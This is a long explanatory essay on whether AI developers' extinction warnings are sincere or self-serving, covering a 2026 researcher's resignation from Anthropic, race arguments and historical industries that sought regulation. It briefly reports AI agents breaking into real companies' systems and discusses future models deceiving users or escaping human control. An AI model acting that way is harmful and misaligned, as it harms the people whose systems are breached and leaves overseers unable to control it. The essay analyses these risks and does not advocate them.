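People may sincerely hold a belief partly because it benefits them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, thinks the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" but tempt the developers because they help with recruiting, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). This doesn't require anyone to lie. A person who thinks AI is a minor convenience won't found a company to build superintelligence, and someone who thinks building it is unforgivable won't stay at such a company for long. The people who remain believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that they should be building it.

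Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, grants that many of the views on safety are "very genuinely held". In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have little to protect them from cheaper competitors. That pressure may make the arguments for restricting those competitors unusually convincing, even to an honest person.

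The reward probably does more to sustain the belief that AI's danger is a reason to keep building than the belief that AI is dangerous, which plenty of people hold without being rewarded. According to the programmer Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei told him in 2017 that the most valuable safety research also helped solve present-day problems, and that people could do it like any other machine learning research. That may well be right, and it means a person can work on safety and make AI more useful in the same job.

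Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, filmed a series of interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. It acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, since it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and compares humanity's odds to a coin toss, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much their rivals constrain them and could simply stop. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her salary.

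## The view that the danger is real and the companies exploit it

Jacob Coxon agrees with his former employers that AI could kill everyone, but he resigned over how they respond to that danger. Critics like him think the warnings are true, and many of them accept that the executives believe their own warnings. They think a company that believes in the danger and builds AI anyway is more to blame than one that doesn't believe in it.

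### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent most of three years at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but believed they had to get there first because no rival would be as responsible.

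Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates the thread into Turkish, includes his reply to that reasoning. He wrote that anyone who joins the race to make AI safe should need extraordinary confidence that no better course exists, and that a private company shouldn't take such a gamble for everyone else. He was optimistic about agreements between American developers, but he thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

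Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher did not accuse anyone of faking safety work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, which he had just accused of gambling with people's lives.

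In his reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger warned that AI could kill all humans and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He added that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

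Within days the post had more than 150 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. He suggests that hostility to data centres had prepared the audience. He also warns that repetition can spread a claim whether or not it is true, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon is credible. Politicians responded almost at once. Axios quoted Senator Chris Murphy on a "blind race to build a death machine first".

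In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) gave Coxon credit for the shares but complained that he produced no documents and named no decision that anyone could reverse. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) dismissed the extinction claim as unsubstantiated and the people making it as unqualified.

The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he took the staff at their word and concluded that the public should be angry. He thinks the companies could stop developing unsupervised agents with hacking tools with almost no loss of revenue. That is probably optimistic, because agents that can work alone for days are a large part of what these companies hope to sell.

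Coxon mostly described what his colleagues believed and how they justified carrying on, and two senior colleagues who still had their jobs confirmed his account. Forlini's complaint would be serious if Coxon had alleged misconduct.

### What a company gains from a danger it believes in

Coxon's career shows how a reputation for taking the danger seriously can help a company recruit researchers who help it to race. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its safety efforts, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report. He found those efforts sincere, but his job was pretraining, which makes models more capable.

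Donors have responded to the same reputation. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then still a non-profit, $30 million and received a seat on its board, mainly to influence how it handled safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Neither would have had much reason to support an AI company whose founders dismissed the danger.

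The evidence that warnings reassure regulators is weaker. In July 2023, the White House accepted voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, and Congress passed no law to bind them. Critics can cite this as support, but Meta and Amazon were among the seven, so a company evidently didn't have to talk about extinction to get those terms.

People who worry about AI risk call the worst version of this safetywashing, which means presenting work or a company as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. The term is modelled on greenwashing, and by 2019 critics were already accusing technology companies of "ethics washing". Adam Scholl popularized the newer term with a short LessWrong post in July 2022. His opening example was the oil company Chevron, which spent little on the butterflies at its two-acre preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about them.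 Scholl granted that greenwashing often does some real good. The same is true of safetywashing, since a company can employ excellent safety researchers and still exaggerate what they have achieved.

Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues gave the word a narrower, more testable meaning in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used standard tests to calculate a general capability score for each of dozens of language models, then checked how closely results on well-known safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely, including tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness. A company could therefore announce progress on safety when it had only trained a bigger, more capable model that scored higher on such tests.

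General promises are harder to test. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (quoted in MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this unless they know when the company thought they conflicted and what it did next.

### "If it will be built anyway, better by us"

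The reasoning that Coxon rejected is older than Anthropic. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Somebody will build superhuman AI before long, whatever we do.
2. The chance of catastrophe depends on who builds it first.
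3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. To be first, or to influence whoever is, we need frontier models and the money to train them.
5. By taking part, we don't add more danger than our greater care removes.
6. Therefore we should build it.

MIRI disputes the second step. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody, however careful, could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, and they call for an international halt. If they are right, being more careful than Google would do little to reduce the danger. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, had earlier given senators a similar assessment of how far humanity was from solving the problem.

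The problem with the third step is that every founder believes it about himself. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they distrusted Google. Amodei and his colleagues lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, left, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each new company was supposed to be a safer alternative, but it also gave the others another competitor to worry about.

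That is why the fifth step matters most. Call the chance of catastrophe *r* if the company stays out. If it joins, it gets there first with probability *p* and then causes a catastrophe with probability *s*. Otherwise a rival wins, whose own risk may have changed to *r′* because it now has to hurry. Joining makes the world safer only if

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *r′* < *r*.

Suppose a careless developer working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. If the newcomer wins half the time and nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes the careless developer hurry and raises its risk to 30%, the overall risk is 20% again, and the newcomer's entry has not reduced it. If the newcomer hurries too and its own risk rises to 15%, the overall risk is 22.5%, higher than if it had never entered. These numbers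 are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Hostility between teams could make disaster more likely, and so could extra teams, especially where taking risks helped a team more than skill did. Surprisingly, the danger also grew when teams knew more about one another's progress. That is a problem for any plan to put outside evaluators in every company, unless the evaluators keep what they learn about capabilities to themselves.

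Anthropic argued publicly in June 2026 that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calls this kind of logic circular and unfalsifiable. The argument is hard to refute from outside because it depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. Coxon, who had worked for two of the rivals, told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this could help justify pushing ahead.

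Alexander, who defends the executives' sincerity, also defends a version of the strategy. He prefers a global pause but doubts that it will happen. As a fallback, he wants the more careful companies to build a lead and spend it on safety just before the others catch up. He therefore opposes telling those companies, or their staff, to stop regardless of what anyone else does. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts in practice to what openly nationalistic technologists want. Both groups call themselves the good guys and conclude that they should go faster. (Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he has admired Alexander since he was a teenager.)

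The fallback also requires Anthropic to have a lead long enough to be useful. In the critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) expects that lead to be less than a month.

### The case for a place at the frontier

Anthropic's best defence is that OpenAI and Google were already competing in 2021, so adding a more careful company may have done little to speed up the race, and it has since changed how the others behave. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety precautions to the dangerous abilities it found in its models. OpenAI published something similar three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Altman also matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators, which he probably would not have done for an academic.

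Studying how the strongest models misbehave requires access to them, and lawmakers listen to companies that matter commercially. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, concedes that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development deliberately. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several other co-founders among the signatories.

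This is a good argument for having been at the frontier, but a weaker one for never pausing there. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes an alternative in which a company would stop its frontier training, move those staff to alignment and existing products, and start again if nobody followed. The company would keep its models, customers and access to officials, but lose some of its lead. Irving admits that it would have to judge whether others were following from ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom act on.

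Employees can also have influence by leaving. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that leaving a major developer and raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon got senators' attention in two days, which few junior researchers manage by staying. But the senators listened because he had been an insider, and each resignation leaves one fewer insider who could do the same.

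### Beliefs that suit the people who hold them

Marks's two reasons, money and a race against worse people, are difficult to separate even for the person who has them. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in a 1990 review that people who want to reach a conclusion look for reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer, and that their wishes affect which reasons they find. A belief formed this way is a motivated belief. The person holds it sincerely and can defend it, but might not hold it in a different job.

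An experiment published in 1995 by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues shows how easily this happens. They gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit over a road accident, made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and paid a bonus for correctly predicting what a judge would award. When students knew their side before reading the papers, plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants on average. When they learned their side after reading, the gap was about $7,000. The bonus gave students a reason to be accurate, but they were still biased, mostly because they had read the evidence with a side already in mind.

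Amodei's fear of AI predates his company, so the opinion to suspect is his judgement that Anthropic should be at the frontier.

People's private conduct can help distinguish a sincere belief from a lie. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the home purchases of finance managers who worked on mortgage securities before the crash of 2008. If these managers had known that house prices were about to collapse, they should have sold their homes or at least waited to buy. They did no better than lawyers or stock analysts, and some bought more property near the peak, so they seem to have believed in what they were selling. Coxon's thread offers a rough parallel in AI. He says that executives soften their words in public and admit to more fear in private. Executives who had invented the danger for investors would presumably do the reverse.

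Motivated belief also predicts that a speaker will tend to be vivid about AI in general and mild about his own next model, because he needs to believe both that the technology is terrifying and that he should be building it. A plainly sincere speaker should be at least as frank about his own next model as about anyone else's, while a cynic who thinks danger sells should be most dramatic about the model he is about to release.

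Some of the record fits. Soares accused Amodei of "softpedaling" in one essay that had five large subsections on benefits and democratic leadership but a single line on loss of control, in a comment quoted by Amadori, in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*. In September Amodei took his main example of dangerous behaviour from OpenAI's agents, although Anthropic's models had also broken into real companies' systems. (He had a respectable reason, since the OpenAI attack involved hundreds of agents working together.)

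Claude Mythos doesn't fit this view well. Anthropic said its new model was too dangerous for general release, which it might have done out of frankness or, as Altman alleged, as a sales tactic. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan doesn't fit either, though he doesn't run the company. Mild statements can also have more ordinary causes. Lawyers worry about what executives say about a product on sale, and they influence the tone of a share prospectus. Or the next model may be much less dangerous than later ones.

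The outside evaluators could provide a better test by recording their own estimate of each model's danger before seeing the developer's, then comparing the two across several companies. If every developer turned out to be accurate about its rivals' models but too optimistic about its own, neither honesty nor salesmanship would easily explain the pattern.

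## Earlier industries that publicised danger or asked to be regulated

Companies in other industries have asked the government to regulate them, and some benefited greatly. Lawsuits and archives have made many of these companies' internal papers available, so historians can study their motives more closely than anyone can yet study those of AI companies, though they still disagree about what the papers prove.

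### The meatpackers and the inspection law of 1906

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel in which Chicago's big meatpackers sold diseased meat and workers fell into the cooking vats. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act that June. In the familiar account, given in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, the book troubled President Theodore Roosevelt, his investigators confirmed what Sinclair had written, and he pushed the law through Congress.

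Gabriel Kolko disputed this account in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), arguing that the 1906 meat inspection law was a victory for the big packers. He called them "warm friends of regulation", especially when it mainly affected their many small competitors. In August 1906 they met officials of the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary promised them the most rigid inspection on earth, and the minutes record loud applause. Swift & Co., one of the largest packers, joined others in running large advertisements that called the law wise. But the law had already passed by then, so the applause shows that the packers liked the result, not that they had asked for it.

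In *Playing the Defense*, the economist Patrick Newman (2024) agrees with Kolko about who gained but not about how. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which campaigns for free markets, and he has little sympathy for the reformers. In his account, the packers first began to favour inspection in the 1880s, after European governments had banned American pork over parasites and disease. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, and a government stamp might win the customers back. An act of 1891 gave the packers federal inspectors at the taxpayer's expense. But the inspectors soon began condemning diseased carcasses, and the packers secretly sold some of the condemned meat to Americans.

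Pressure for the 1891 act also came from the packers' opponents. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces it partly to local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and to the farmers who sold the packers their animals.

In May 1906 the Senate passed a much tougher bill by Albert Beveridge of Indiana. It would have made the packers pay for inspection and let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules for their plants. The packers fought it, and Louis Swift and Thomas Wilson, the general manager of another large packer, worked with two friendly congressmen on a House bill that put the cost back on taxpayers. Wilson told a House committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller firms had a "tremendous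 advantage" because nobody inspected their meat or condemned their animals. The Senate gave way in late June.

The final law kept the sanitary rules, which the big packers could meet without much rebuilding. According to Newman, 923 packers traded across state lines in 1906, and only 300 did four years later. The industry estimated that the law raised the price of meat by three to five cents a pound, or about a quarter. Profits at Armour & Co. rose from 6% of its net worth to more than 9% over the same four years.

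These figures probably exaggerate what the law did for the big packers. Several come from the trade press or from packers who resented the cost. Firms that the department thought too small to deserve an inspector had to give up interstate trade but could still sell meat in their own state, so the 623 missing packers did not necessarily close. The comparison of Armour's profits starts from a poor year, because *The Jungle* had driven down sales. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, but the First World War multiplied exports during that period, and by 1929 their share had fallen to 58%.

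Newman treats nearly everyone involved as self-interested, saying that the reformers wanted government jobs and fame and that Beveridge wanted glory. Some of them surely did, but by that standard hardly any public-health law would count as public-spirited. Libecap and Law (2003), in *Corruption and Reform*, offer a less suspicious explanation. New methods had let producers cheapen food in ways that customers couldn't easily see, so some people wanted regulation for a competitive advantage and others wanted it so they would know what they were eating. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, by the same two economists, concludes that producers seeking an advantage, reformers worried about quality, and journalists and officials with their own interests all helped to pass the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which Roosevelt signed on the same day as the meat law. A similar mixture seems the most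 plausible explanation of the meat law too, and honest inspection benefited buyers of tinned beef whether or not Armour also made money from it.

### DuPont and the ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

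DuPont at first defended CFCs. It helped to pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that industries connected with the chemicals employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, notes that two weeks later a trade magazine reported that the company's chairman had called the theory "a science fiction tale".

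*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reconstructs what happened next, with help from DuPont officials. Consumer companies began to drop CFCs from spray cans in 1975, and the American government then banned most such uses. European producers carried on. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban and were left with more factories than they needed, so their prices barely kept up with inflation for over a decade. DuPont had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were toxic or too expensive. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new studies suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had thought. A DuPont executive later explained that substitutes could never compete while customers could still buy the cheaper CFCs.

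In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tried. In September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits on CFCs.

By then DuPont also had commercial reasons to want limits on CFCs. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Making them required difficult chemistry and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep most competitors out. Customers could bear the increase because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of the equipment. If a refrigerator contained $2 worth of the old chemical, a tenfold price rise would add $18 to its cost. But customers had no reason to switch to the more expensive substitutes, and a treaty limiting CFCs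 would give them one.

American regulation also looked likely whether or not DuPont supported it. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and won a settlement that required the agency to decide on domestic CFC production. A purely American ban would have left European companies free to sell CFCs that DuPont couldn't, as the spray-can ban had, while a treaty would bind them all.

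The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required its members to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA had wanted a complete phase-out within ten. DuPont had accepted that there would be a rule but was still fighting over its speed. This explains why the NRDC remembers the chemical industry as an opponent while DuPont was publicly supporting limits.

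In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its managers later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this because they think the company had made its choice in 1986. If so, the manager may still have been telling the truth, since his colleagues would have had no need to discuss the finances of a decision they had already made.

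*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Brigitte Smith, 1998) shows that DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, four decades before the company backed the ban. The popular story that DuPont backed it because the patents were running out doesn't fit these dates. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress imposed a windfall tax on the remaining CFCs and limited many of the substitutes because they also harmed ozone, though much less. Electronics manufacturers had been buying the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs to clean circuit boards. Instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement, they switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Other substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2017 Chemours, a company DuPont had spun off, asked the EPA for help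 with the next generation of coolants. It also wanted to hold off more environmentally friendly alternatives, according to The Intercept (2018).

Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance behind the treaty a coalition of "the green and the greedy", much like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. Although DuPont hoped to profit, the environmentalists were right that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which has been slowly recovering since the ban.

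### Philip Morris, Monsanto and Mattel

In the 1990s Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, joined other tobacco companies in suing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it tried to regulate cigarettes. From 2000 the company campaigned for FDA regulation. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone searched its internal documents for *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) and concluded that it wanted to repair a bad image that was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. It also hoped that regulation would help it in court.

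*Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes how heavy legal defeats and falling public esteem led Philip Morris to concede in 1997 that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". The next year it and three other companies agreed to pay American states $206 billion over 25 years. An internal memo from 1998, published in extracts by the anti-tobacco writer Anne Landman, recommended supporting regulation to preserve the principle that adults may choose to smoke. A 1999 company presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*.

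Philip Morris's market research found that 63% of the public expected FDA regulation to make people believe that cigarettes could be safe. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) quotes Malone warning that health campaigners should therefore be careful with any bill the company liked. When Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, it had evidently considered the same risk, because the act restricts companies from suggesting that FDA regulation makes their products less harmful.

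Philip Morris's biggest competitors opposed the bill, and some called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Limits on advertising and new products tend to protect the leading brand, and Philip Morris had about half the American market. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that after the law passed, cigarette companies sued and persuaded a court to strike down graphic warnings in 2012. Philip Morris did not join that lawsuit. Its support for regulation may have raised its rivals' costs, but the law also gave the government real power over the most lethal consumer product on sale, as most health groups had wanted for years.

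In late 1986, before Monsanto had any genetically modified products to sell, four of its executives visited Vice President George Bush to request regulation of genetically modified food. One of them later told the New York Times, "we bugged him for regulation" (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001). The executives expected government rules to reassure a nervous public, and feared that consumers would reject the whole technology without them. Officials in the Reagan administration, which was removing regulations, were reluctant at first. They gave in partly because Monsanto raised the possibility of hearings in Congress.

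Regulation did not always reassure people. In 1987 scientists in California sprayed strawberry plants with modified bacteria while wearing the protective suits that regulations required, and photographs of them caused alarm around the world.

New managers took over at Monsanto in the early 1990s and decided that research had settled whether genetically modified foods were safe. In 1992 the administration adopted a policy that let companies sell most of these foods without government approval or labels, over the objections of several FDA scientists. The policy made the foods easier to sell in America, but it also greatly helped the campaign against them. Jeremy Rifkin, who led the opposition, told the New York Times that compulsory tests and labels would have made it harder for him to mobilise people. European markets closed to the products, and by 2001 Monsanto had merged with a drug company.

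Critics still disagree about whether Monsanto wanted too much regulation or too little. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, complains in *BIO's 'Cooperation' With Regulators* that the industry's trade group, influenced by Monsanto and other giants, readily accepted regulation and even proposed it. *U.S. GMO Policy is Legacy of Vice President Dan Quayle*, from a campaign group, complains that the rules were too weak and quotes a remark in *Nature* that companies wanted regulators to persuade consumers but also wanted the hurdles as low as possible. Both complaints could be right if Monsanto mainly wanted the government's endorsement.

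The toymaker Mattel recalled about 20 million toys in 2007, some because of lead paint and most because of small magnets that children could swallow. That September the big American toy companies asked the federal government to make safety testing compulsory. In August 2008 President George W. Bush signed a law that required independent laboratories to test children's products, but it let manufacturers use their own laboratories if regulators approved them. A year later regulators approved seven of Mattel's laboratories. People who made wooden toys at home had recalled nothing, but they faced testing fees that could exceed what they earned from a design. Congress eased the rules for the smallest producers in 2011.

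### Businesses that sold protection

A company can also profit from a danger somebody else creates. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. This supposed shortfall was called the missile gap. Estimates of the Soviet force for 1961 fell as better evidence came in.

| Source of the estimate | Soviet long-range missiles in 1961 |
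|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, 1958 | 1,000 |
| American intelligence agencies, February 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of the year |
| American intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later historians | about 4 |

Satellite photographs explain most of the fall between the second and third rows. The United States had more such missiles than the Soviet Union all along.

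Military contractors gained from fear of a missile gap, but the most influential claims about it came from the Air Force, journalists such as Joseph Alsop, and Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, who used the issue in his presidential campaign. But Robert Sprague, whose electronics company did military work, helped lead a committee that in 1957 secretly advised President Eisenhower to spend some $44 billion more on defence over five years. Contractors also filled magazines with advertisements showing their missiles. Eisenhower, who doubted that the gap existed, complained about these advertisements in January 1961, the day after he warned of the "military-industrial complex".

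Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters within weeks of taking office that he could find no missile gap. The administration still went on to order a thousand Minuteman missiles from Boeing. The claim of a gap had helped to raise the money, but the order suggests that it was never the only reason for the spending. In *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), the historian Christopher Preble argues that Kennedy also wanted defence contracts to revive the economy.

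In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins objected that officials and consultants were predicting catastrophic cyberattacks without evidence that the public could check, often citing classified information. They also thought that alarmists confused spying and vandalism, which were common, with attacks that could kill thousands of people, which had never happened.

Their examples included Mike McConnell, a former director of national intelligence who had become an executive at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy with large government contracts. In February 2010 he wrote in the Washington Post that the United States was losing a cyberwar. Within two months his company had won military cybersecurity contracts worth about $34 million. Such contracts take longer than that to prepare, so his article probably didn't win them, but it did help make the case for such spending.

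Brito and Watkins wrote before hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine in 2015, and before the 2017 NotPetya attack did around $10 billion of damage. Security companies had been right that such attacks were possible, but no cyberattack has yet killed people on the scale of the worst predictions.

### Industries that played the danger down

Most companies with a dangerous product have denied the danger, and for a long time this worked. Kayser-Bril describes how the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, after research had linked smoking to cancer, and decided to ask for more evidence. In 1969 a Brown & Williamson executive described the strategy in a memo, writing that "doubt is our product". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies were still telling Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. The FDA gained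 the authority to regulate tobacco 55 years after the Plaza meeting.

The nuclear industry is a closer match to AI than the tobacco industry is, because smokers mainly endanger themselves, while a meltdown would mostly harm people who had no say in building the plant. Kayser-Bril writes that the nuclear industry always played down either the risk of a catastrophe or its size.

The American nuclear industry used the risk of a catastrophic accident to get a law it wanted from Congress. Insurers would cover each reactor for only about $60 million. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Reactor manufacturers told Congress that they could not risk going ahead without protection from claims on that scale. The Price-Anderson Act, passed later that year, limited the industry's total liability for an accident to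 $560 million and had the government pay most of it. The companies did not have to exaggerate the danger to benefit from it. They told the public, correctly, that such an accident was extremely unlikely, and they told lawmakers that the remaining risk was still too much for them to bear.

### When asking for rules paid

The companies that sought regulation had some circumstances in common.

| Company | Pressure it already faced | Advantage over competitors | Influence on the text | Result |
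|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large meatpackers | A Senate bill that made them pay for inspection | Modern plants, already inspected | Helped to draft the House bill | Inspection at public expense and fewer interstate competitors |
| DuPont | A legal settlement and the ozone hole | Research on substitutes | Pressed for a slower timetable | A market for dearer chemicals, smaller than it expected |
| Philip Morris | Lawsuits and public hostility | About half the market | Worked closely with legislators | A law that its main competitors opposed |
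| Monsanto | Public unease | The lead in a new field | Got the rules it asked the White House for | Easy approval, then a backlash |
| Mattel | Its own recalls | Its own laboratories | Lobbied on the bill | Permission to test its own toys |

Regulation was already likely when the meatpackers, DuPont and the toymakers supported it, so they were choosing only whether to try to influence the rules. Philip Morris and Monsanto fit this pattern less well. The Supreme Court ruled in March 2000 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco without a new law, so Philip Morris could have opposed regulation for longer. It was under more pressure from juries than from legislators. Monsanto had to persuade a reluctant government to regulate it.

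In every case where the company clearly gained, it could comply more cheaply than its rivals or had a substitute to sell. DuPont's substitutes for CFCs are the best example. Without them, a limit on CFCs would have been just another loss for a business that was barely profitable.

Influence over the wording of the rules may have mattered most. The meatpackers opposed one inspection bill in May and praised another in July, and the main difference for them was who paid. But a company could also have too much influence. Monsanto got almost everything it asked for in 1992, and the resulting rules were so weak that they no longer reassured anyone.

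These cases can't show how often the strategy works. Historians and critics remember them because a company asked for regulation and seemed to benefit. Companies that lost money because of the rules they asked for, or whose requests produced no rules, make less interesting stories. A fair test would track the outcome of every such request in an industry.

### How the AI warnings differ

None of these companies told the public that its own product might end humanity or do anything close to that. The packers vouched for their own meat and cast doubt on their competitors'. DuPont accepted that CFCs were harmful when it was ready to sell something else, twelve years after outside chemists had said so. Philip Morris admitted as little as it could when lawsuits threatened to ruin it, and Monsanto's executives said they were confident that their food was safe. Usually, outsiders raised the alarm,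 the company resisted, and it asked for rules when resistance became too expensive.

Several founders of AI companies warned of the danger themselves, years before any legislature was close to regulating them. A wish to shape an unavoidable law therefore can't explain what Amodei said in 2013 or what Altman said in 2015, though it could still explain why a company supports a particular bill now.

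OpenAI and Anthropic also have no substitute product like DuPont's, so they would have little else to sell if governments banned frontier models. The nearest equivalent is a model that customers and officials consider safer than competing models. It would be valuable under a rule that kept dangerous models off the market, but worthless under a complete ban. A company that followed DuPont's example would therefore ask for strict standards and oppose a ban.

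AI companies partly resemble sellers of protection such as Boeing, because they offer tools to defend against attacks that other AI systems make possible. But Boeing did not build the Soviet missiles, whereas a frontier developer that warns about AI is also warning about its own products. A government that believed the warning might shut the company down instead of buying from it.

The older dangers were also easier to check. Within a few years, aircraft measurements of chlorine over Antarctica confirmed the warnings about the ozone layer, and satellite counts of missile sites disproved the missile gap. Researchers can test whether an AI model helps with hacking or deceives its users, but no comparable measurement can settle whether a future model would escape human control.

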